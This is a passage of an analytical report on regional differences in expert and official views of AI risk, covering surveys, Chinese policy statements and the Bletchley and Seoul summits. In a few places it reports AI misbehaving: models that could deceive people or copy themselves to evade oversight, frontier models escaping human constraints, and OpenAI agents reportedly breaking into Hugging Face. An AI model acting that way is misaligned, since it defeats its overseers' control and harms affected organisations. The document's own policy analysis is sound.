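Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has answered most of these criticisms. Some critics suspected that people already worried about extinction were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. The median estimate was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought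 to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the result.

It is a weaker reply to the complaint about wording, because people who have barely thought about a question are the most likely to be swayed by how it is worded. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, so the effect on them may be smaller, but their 5% still should not be read as a measurement of the risk.

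Dietterich's objection to the assumption about future machines is weaker. It applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the basic extinction question didn't include that assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

Grace's other defence is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or regulates AI is already guessing what the technology will do, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than a minister's unstated ones. She also argues that the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She is clearly right on that narrow point, since at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues are less fair when they write that her survey leaves no room for other framings of risk, because it included the 11 scenarios, and extinction did not crowd out misinformation or inequality.

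A flawed survey question can still be useful for comparing regions if the flaw affects all respondents equally. But phrases such as "severe disempowerment" may mean different things to people who studied in Tehran and people who studied in Toronto, and the published comparisons don't test for that.

The two teams also disagree about whose survey was better. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The London team emailed 99,516 people. O'Donovan and colleagues count the 7,595 who started the survey (7.6%), while AI Impacts counts only the 4,260 in the final data (4.3%). The 4.3% figure is the fairer comparison with the Berkeley survey's 15%, though most respondents to that survey could also claim a $50 reward.

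Response rates can differ by region too. People with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to answer the Berkeley survey. They also expected advanced AI sooner and gave extinction a higher median probability, so AI Impacts infers that a balanced sample would have produced slightly more alarming results.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues in the Berkeley survey didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Sambasivan and colleagues presented their interviews about caste and algorithms in India at one of those conferences. Researchers who published only at those conferences could not have received an invitation, so even with a high response rate, the survey was likely to miss many of the people who study the harms that Indian and African critics had described.

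### How few answers come from the South

Respondents to the London survey worked in 92 countries, led by the US (25%), the UK (11%) and China (8%). Only 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those were in China or India. The other 45 low- and middle-income countries had about 286 respondents in total, an average of roughly six each.

With only six respondents from a country, each answer shifts the result by 17 percentage points, so no national result would be meaningful. Pooling all 286 respondents doesn't help much. If 3.4% of them named existential risk, that would be about ten people, and the usual margin of error would give a range of about 1% to 6%. Researchers in these countries could be 50% less or 50% more likely than their colleagues elsewhere to name it, and either difference would be hard to detect. Pooling also hides any differences between countries such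 as Senegal and Vietnam.

Language narrows the sample further, because the survey was in English and the team invited only people who had published in English. A Brazilian researcher who writes about police cameras in Portuguese for a Brazilian journal was unlikely to be invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether researchers' worries varied by gender, type of employer, optimism, belief that general AI is inevitable, and the view that the public misunderstands AI, but they did not include country. To make comparisons with British opinion polls safer, they did check whether researchers in the UK differed markedly on the major issues, and found that they did not. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men. Chinese and Indian respondents could have differed from Americans by as much, and there were enough of them to make the comparison worthwhile.

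The panel that Saeri and colleagues questioned between September and November 2025 was more varied by profession, with lawyers, officials and policy researchers as well as engineers. Its 272 members came from 37 countries. They judged five risks the most severe over the next five years:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- races between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
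- concentration of power
- false or misleading information

The average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order within the five means little. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and false information a 12.8% chance, so a government that cared mainly about avoiding disaster would put these two much further apart than the averages do.

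When the experts picked their top concerns instead, concentrated power came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks. AI races and false information dropped out of the top five.

Concentrated power thus ranked high both ways on a mostly Western panel, even though critics often present it as a concern of the South. The same is partly true of environmental damage, and of inequality and unemployment. These two risks were among five that still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, affordable efforts to reduce each risk. The African Union's strategy also names environmental damage and unemployment. However, only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm and so could rate its severity.

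None of this shows what experts outside the West thought. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, and at most 29 were from Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and Africa combined.

Simple arithmetic shows how little the overall percentages reveal about such a small group. Suppose the 79% holds for the whole panel. Weapons and cyberattacks were a top concern for 26.8% of all experts, and this is a weighted average of the two groups:

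26.8% = 0.79 × (share in Europe and North America) + 0.21 × (share elsewhere)

If 50% of the experts elsewhere picked this risk, they contribute 10.5 points to the published figure. The other 16.3 points must come from experts in Europe and North America, of whom 20.6% (16.3 ÷ 0.79) would have picked it. The experts elsewhere would then be more than twice as likely to pick it, but the published figure would be the same. That figure is also consistent with nobody elsewhere picking the risk, which would make the share in Europe and North America 33.9%, or with everybody elsewhere picking it, which would make that share 7.3%.

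Larger panels would help only if the organisers changed how they recruit. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database of experts, nominations from participants, professional networks and a public form. People tend to nominate colleagues they know, so a panel that starts in Boston and Brisbane is likely to draw mostly from English-speaking universities. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had wider contacts and polled about 350 experts from 68 countries in 2024. About three-quarters were worried about damage to the integrity of information, and a similar share about the concentration of wealth and power. But the advisory body also relied on its own networks, so its poll mainly reflects the views of people already connected to international discussions of AI.

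Single-country surveys can avoid some of these problems, and China has had several since 2021. For most African and Latin American countries, the available evidence still comes mainly from interviews, declarations and policy documents.

### Risks in English-language news

News coverage is easier to collect from many countries than researchers' opinions. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the 16,312 that described harms from AI and to categorize those harms.

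"Societal" risks, which include job losses, deception and political manipulation, were the most common in every region. They appeared in 55.6% of African articles, the highest share, and 43% of Middle Eastern articles, the lowest. Risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, were the second most common in every region. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of all articles. The share was 9% in Europe, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa.

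This fits the idea that African debate concentrates on present harms, but it is evidence about editors, not researchers. The study covered only English-language outlets, none of them in Latin America, and 43% of the articles came from the US. The African articles, 4% of the total, came only from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, and nearly half of the Asian articles were Indian. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values and the influence of technology companies may make English-language coverage more alike than the countries themselves are.

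The sorting also had problems. The printed instructions to GPT-4o define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong text. The mistake seems to have had a limited effect. In a test on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found 95% of those they had called existential, although about a quarter of the harms it put in that category didn't belong there. If it counted unequal access as existential risk, the African figure, already the lowest, may be too high.

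A more serious limitation is that Allaham and colleagues compared regions only on the six categories of harm that the model recognised reliably. They left out concentrated power, where the model found just 27% of the harms they had labelled, and the category that included unequal access, where it found 57%. These are two of the concerns on which regions might be expected to differ most.

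## Chinese researchers and officials on present harms and loss of control, 2021 to 2026

International surveys include too few people from most non-Western countries to support conclusions about those countries. Researchers in China have run their own surveys, but the results seem to conflict. About two-thirds of participants in one survey saw advanced AI as a danger to human existence, compared with about a sixth in another. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the wording and in who answered.

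### Wanting strong AI in spite of the risk

Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and his colleague Kang Sun ran a 13-question online survey about AI that equals or surpasses people in every respect. They shared the link on the messaging app WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses between 18 May and 14 July 2021, which they reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*.

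Of these participants, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk, and 77.13% thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45.5% must have held both views, because the two shares add up to 145.5%.

The two views are compatible. The first question was only whether a risk existed, so someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both say yes. The question about development didn't mention speed or conditions. About 69% of respondents also thought that strong AI could live in harmony with people, and most saw a lot to gain, above all from machines taking over mental and repetitive work. Respondents most often chose 2050 as the date strong AI would arrive, which left almost thirty years to make it safe.

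The sample is a bigger problem. Only 29% of participants worked in AI research or development, and 38% came from professions outside the sciences and humanities. Anyone with the link could answer, so no response rate can be calculated. The organisers ran a centre for long-term AI, and people who follow such a centre may be unusually worried about strong AI, unusually keen on it, or both. Zeng and Sun report that people outside AI were more likely than those in the field to see an existential risk.

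They also invited 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation. In this group, 44 of 61 people (72.13%) saw an existential risk. This is only weak evidence that the most senior experts worried more, because if two fewer had seen a risk, the percentage would have been almost the same as for everyone else.

When participants described the risks of strong AI in their own words, they most often wrote that people might be unable to control it. Many also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. The question was only about strong AI, so the answers don't show whether anyone considered loss of control more urgent than, say, face recognition.

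### Students who put surveillance first

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, to rank AI risks by how much they concerned them. Surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common first choice, at 26.64%. Existential risk was the second most common, but misinformation ranked above it when lower choices also counted.

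In a separate question about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. A student could think both that extinction is among the worst things AI might do and that nuclear war is more likely to cause it. American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them nearly the same question in 2023, so the low rank isn't unique to China.

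Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, compared with 68.41% for existential risk in the 2021 survey. This gap is poor evidence that fear had fallen, because the two surveys' questions differed. Zeng and Sun's participants were judging strong AI, so they could call it dangerous even if they doubted that anyone would build it. The students were judging "machines with AI", and only half of them expected AI to become more intelligent than people. They were also answering a question about how worried they were, and people can accept that a danger exists without worrying about it.

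In the earlier survey, 89% of participants chose a date for the arrival of strong AI, including 2050 and the other early dates. Corvino and Li misread this result, writing that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

Their own article puts support for government regulation of AI at 31% in its summary but 85.3% in its main text. The higher figure is right, because it adds up to 100% with the 6.03% who disagreed and the 8.65% who were neutral or unsure. The 31% seems to be 85.31% with the digits before the decimal point missing. The same error probably explains why the share who doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the US is 60.7% in the main text but 7% in the summary.

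The students wanted rules much more than they wanted a slowdown. About 35% supported a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems, compared with 51% to 61% of American adults in polls from 2023. Zeng's centre found a similar pattern in another Chinese survey, cited by Corvino and Li. In that survey, 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 90.81% wanted a compulsory ethics and safety framework for large models in public-facing services.

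Political caution may have affected some of these answers. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may say what seems safe, which could have raised support for regulation and for cooperation with the US, since the government favours both. Caution is unlikely to have raised concern about surveillance, and may have lowered it. But the survey option didn't specify who was watching, so some students may have been thinking of shopping apps rather than police cameras.

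### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Many arguments about loss of control rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until people no longer take part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism there.

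Most of the 25 interviewees worked at American companies and universities, and Field and colleagues quote only one of them about China, a professor from there. He said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies only wanted to make money from AI. Field and colleagues call their evidence on national differences speculative. They also heard of similar doubts in Germany and the UK, so Silicon Valley may be the exception rather than China.

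The professor's account of the companies may already be out of date. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Chinese laboratory leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which would fit both accounts.

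### How the warnings reached official texts

The students' first concern was surveillance, but Chinese regulators wrote their first binding rules to control content. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the regulators' immediate priority was "content security", which meant keeping AI output from undermining the Communist Party's control of information. They regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules require companies to evaluate their models' safety, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content.

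Concern about loss of control came from a small group of well-connected scientists. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua who also advises the State Council, chaired the committee that wrote them. In May 2023 several Chinese academics signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yi Zeng, one of the signatories, warned the UN Security Council about extinction that July.

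Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that if nobody acted, "we are going to be eliminated".

Zeng's order of priorities is close to the opposite of the one that commentators often attribute to the Global South. He explained it in a January 2026 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (彭飞 and 曾毅, 2026). In the English excerpts, published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models. He thinks superintelligence is the harder problem, because training a model on human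 feedback will probably not work on something much cleverer than its trainers. He would rather slow down than risk an irreversible mistake. At a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that April, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to Pekingnology's transcript.

Diplomats adopted some of this language early. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, as telling the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence, and it chose quotations that make China look willing to negotiate. In October 2023 the foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to stay under human control, an international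 institution within the UN framework, and equal rights for all countries to develop AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that would hold other countries back.

The Party's domestic documents changed more slowly. In July 2024 its leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, which they grouped with public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, a list much like the State Council's from 2017.

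In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework. It covers flawed data, misuse, bias and lost jobs, as well as the possibility that AI will acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Both versions are non-binding guidance.

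In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen top leaders, held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. President Xi Jinping repeated this wording in Shanghai in July 2026 and added that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Party writers have since copied the wording, which shows that the leadership approved it. Their repetition isn't independent evidence of concern, because they are expected to follow the leader's phrasing.

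It is hard to prove that the scientists caused any of this. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi, and that intellectuals help shape it. The link is direct for the 2021 norms, since Xue chaired the committee. For the later texts, the only evidence is that officials said similar things a year or two after scientists did.

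### An association with no budget of its own

The scientists' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Zeng take part. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said the government supported it, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which department supported it.

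In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Some members tested models, but the association itself mainly represented China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, putting safety before development in English and reversing the order in Chinese.

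The launch statement also differs between its English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would commit people to a specific limit. Both versions mention existential risk, so the association raised the subject with Chinese readers as well as foreign ones.

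### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published the starkest warning so far, under the byline Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") begins with harms that have already happened: deepfakes of politicians, algorithmic bias, and AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems. It then discusses autonomous weapons and the danger that an algorithm's misjudgment could escalate a war. The essay describes signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints as still more alarming. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival.

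According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers doubted that it marked a change of policy, since a journal can print a view without the leadership adopting it. The Chinese term translated as "explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the editors evidently stood by the passage, because they ran it again eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?").

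The essay proposes much milder remedies than its diagnosis would suggest. It recommends tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, clear safety red lines, and room for industry to experiment, but it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust between rivals, but it would postpone cooperation on the danger the author finds most alarming.

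### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning

One explanation for the new language is that Chinese leaders have come to fear losing control of AI. Another is that talk of shared danger gives China a place in negotiations, an argument against US export controls, and support among developing countries.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as positioning. Yao and Zeng gave their warnings to Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones, and Zeng asked for a slowdown that his own government had not endorsed. The association also concentrated on catastrophic risks just as other countries were moving away from them. When France and India announced safety institutes in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. If the Chinese government had only wanted to please its partners, it could have left the subject out too.

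Other evidence suggests the opposite. Fu used her article about the association to argue that open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, have safety advantages over Western companies' closed models. In July 2026, agents from the US company OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026), a later commentary on Qiushi's website, treated loss of control as a real risk but blamed it on America's neglect of safety. It also rejected any refusal to develop AI. The Qiushi essay itself attacks countries that impose export controls, and it came out three days before Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen.

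Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, describes claims about AI risk as strategic positioning more openly than most foreign critics do. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), she argues that countries compete to define the risk because the definition determines who gets to manage it. In her account, American talk of existential risk makes American companies essential partners, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. She extends the argument to companies and academic professions. Her argument explains why everyone's warnings suit their interests, but it can't show that a particular warning is insincere, because people can benefit from warning about something they really fear.

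Singer and colleagues think the scientists' concern is real, but that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. This explanation fits the evidence best, at least up to mid-2025. The scientists had gained seats and changed official texts. 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had also signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry, which suggested that the work programme had changed too. But a government that feared losing control of AI would presumably pay for independent tests of its own companies' models, and the association had no visible budget for them.

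Events in 2026 somewhat strengthen the case that official concern is sincere, because Xi himself now speaks of loss of control. That September, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short account added little detail. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have said and done the same things.

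### What developing countries asked for in Shanghai

China proposed an international body for AI in July 2025. A year later, at the start of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The founders make up about 15% of the UN's membership. They say they aim to work on global AI governance from the perspective of the Global South.

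The Qiushi essay presents the organisation as China's answer to appeals from developing countries. To show the need, it cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay calls for developing countries to receive computing power, training and lightweight applications.

Delegates from poorer countries mostly asked for access to AI. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports their warning that regulation could stifle AI industries that had barely begun. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to join the AI economy. Xue, speaking at the same conference, wanted an international consensus and compatible national rules.

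Enkhbayar and Zeng would therefore want different things from the new organisation. Zeng wants the countries with the most advanced AI, which don't include Mongolia, to hold back until they can make superintelligence safe. China could do both by restraining its leading laboratories and sending Mongolia computers and teachers. But Beijing was courting developing countries with training and infrastructure, which are easier for it to offer than limits on its own companies.

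## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the first safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul six months later. The summits led to safety promises from companies, a network of government testing bodies, and the International AI Safety Report. Several African, Latin American and Asian governments took part from the start, but far fewer helped decide what to test or what the report should cover.

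### Who went to Bletchley

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 governments besides the host's. Those from Africa, Latin America and Asia were:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- Latin America: Brazil (Chile isn't on the list, but it signed the summit's declaration)
- East and Southeast Asia: China, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
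- South Asia: India
- the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The list names organisations, not individual researchers. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on it, at least six were from these regions: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, the National University of Singapore, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The list included no African or Indian universities.

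Companies were even more concentrated. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies, half of them headquartered in the US. One, Rise Networks, was Nigerian. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had explained in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, which are good reasons to limit numbers but don't explain the choice of attendees.

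### What the declaration promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers both present harms and frontier risks. One paragraph lists fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and other issues, and calls them all "critically important" and urgent to address. The next focuses on frontier AI, expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

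The governments undertook to do more about frontier risks than about bias and privacy, though the two kinds of harm otherwise look fairly equal. On bias and privacy, they welcomed efforts in existing forums. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build capacity. On frontier risks, they resolved to cooperate more closely, build a shared scientific understanding, develop national policies and support a research network. The text therefore covered harms such as caste bias, but the signatories left the work on them to others.

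One argument for dividing the work this way was that UNESCO already had a Recommendation on AI ethics, while no international body was testing frontier models. But the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Some participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as frontier risks, and some pointed out that developing countries would feel AI's effects even if they couldn't build it. The summary doesn't attribute these views to anyone, so we can't tell from it whether the disagreement followed regional lines.

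The UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for a programme to support responsible AI in Africa. But the donors must have agreed on most of it before the summit, and the money went to a separate programme that didn't give African researchers a part in testing frontier models.

A smaller group set out the plan for that testing on the second day. The UK government said in a statement to Parliament that the declaration's 28 signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. Its *Safety Testing* (2023) names only ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Together they have about a seventh of the world's people. The list omits China, India and every African and Latin American country.

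These governments planned to test new models before and after release, working with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They would share results, when safe, with countries where companies would deploy the models, and would try to help developing countries learn to run such tests. The ten countries and the EU later signed the main texts at Seoul, and most members of the testing network came from the same group.

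### What changed at Seoul

According to The Korea Times (2024), the Seoul summit presented innovation and inclusion as new goals alongside safety. The leaders' declaration calls the three goals interrelated. But only the ten countries and the EU from the second day at Bletchley signed it. Developing countries signed a separate ministerial statement the next day.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, including Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Brazil and China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement. China signed again at the Paris summit in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

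The ministers went beyond the Bletchley text by calling for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, asking developers to consider their use of energy and other resources, and supporting joint research and training with developing countries. These additions match complaints that African and Indian researchers had made for years, although the statement doesn't record who proposed them.

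Neither Seoul text mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, which critics in India and Latin America had ranked among the most important risks. The Bletchley declaration had included "fairness" and "bias mitigation". In the Seoul texts, inclusion mostly meant sharing in AI's benefits and taking part in its development. A government can support that without admitting that its own welfare or policing software treats some citizens unfairly, which may help explain why so many could sign.

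The ministers were also more specific about frontier risks than about inclusion, for which their statement gave no deadline or sum of money. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to define thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

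Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives each company's home country. Nine were American and none was British. The other seven were:

- Cohere (Canada)
- Mistral AI (France)
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates)
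- Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea)
- Zhipu (China)

Companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop a model if they couldn't reduce those risks enough. The Chinese company Zhipu joined even though China's government didn't sign the ministers' statement, so a country's companies and its government could take different positions at the same summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

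No African, Latin American or South Asian company was among the first 16, which is unsurprising because the promises concerned frontier models. A second pledge in Seoul was more relevant to concerns about disinformation. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reports that Korean companies, including Kakao, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, and several American ones promised measures such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

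### How the testing network chose its members

At Seoul the leaders also said they intended to build a network "among key partners" for the science of AI safety. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were the European Commission, Kenya, and all ten countries from the second day at Bletchley except Germany and Italy.

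The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding statement (2024) sets out no rules for admission. Having a safety institute helped, but it can't have been a strict requirement, because Kenya was the only member that had not set up a dedicated one (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025). The statement allows for this by referring to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

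Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one that isn't a rich country. It joined before it had an institute to do the testing, so it depends heavily on what its partners share. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute for the whole continent, which could run tests and argue for African priorities abroad. Until such an institute exists, Kenya's membership is weak evidence that Africans influence the network's work.

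Inclusion was one of the network's four founding priorities, alongside research, testing and guidance. The members promised to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", but this promise doesn't give other countries a vote on what the members study.

### What the joint tests covered

The network's first joint test, in late 2024, was a trial run on Llama 3.1, a model from the US company Meta. It covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The second test, in 2025, checked the safeguards of two other models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third test examined AI agents, which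 carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

The Swahili and Telugu tests are the best evidence that the work programme changed, because people had to translate the prompts and judge the answers. The harms they tested for were less new. The language test checked whether a model would help a Swahili speaker commit a crime, but it had no category for bias, so it didn't measure whether the model would treat that person fairly. There is also little reason to credit Kenya with the choice of languages, since Singapore's institute led the exercise and Telugu is an Indian language, although India wasn't a member.

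In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

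The members have since concentrated on how to run a good test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement. One is that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. African researchers have taken up the larger question of whether a test made in London works in an African setting.

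In 2026 the network finished its first best-practice guide, written for outside organisations that test models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a purpose and suitable tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping proper records. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on unsettled questions. The French paper may be the most useful to poorer countries, because it advises testers with little money to work out first which decision a result would inform, and then to start with cheap tests.

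These methods work for almost any harm. A researcher in Delhi could measure caste bias with the same guide that a researcher in London uses to measure hacking ability. But if the members recommend only methods, each institute decides which harms to test. Eight of the ten members are rich countries, and a ninth, the Commission, represents a mostly rich bloc.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

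The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The UN and every country at Bletchley could each nominate one member of an advisory panel. The panel would comment on drafts, but Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording.

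Governments nominated different kinds of people. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists academics for Brazil, Chile, China (Yi Zeng) and India. Kenya nominated an official from its ICT ministry, Nigeria a ministerial adviser, and Rwanda the head of a technology policy centre. The African seats mostly went to people who work for or with governments. These nominees may not represent African researchers, who might want to study harms that those governments cause.

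The writers came from a narrower group than the panel. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, lists 28 writers. Two worked for organisations in Asia, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Concordia AI. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides Bengio, and only the one from Concordia AI worked outside Europe and North America. Neither edition lists a writer with an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

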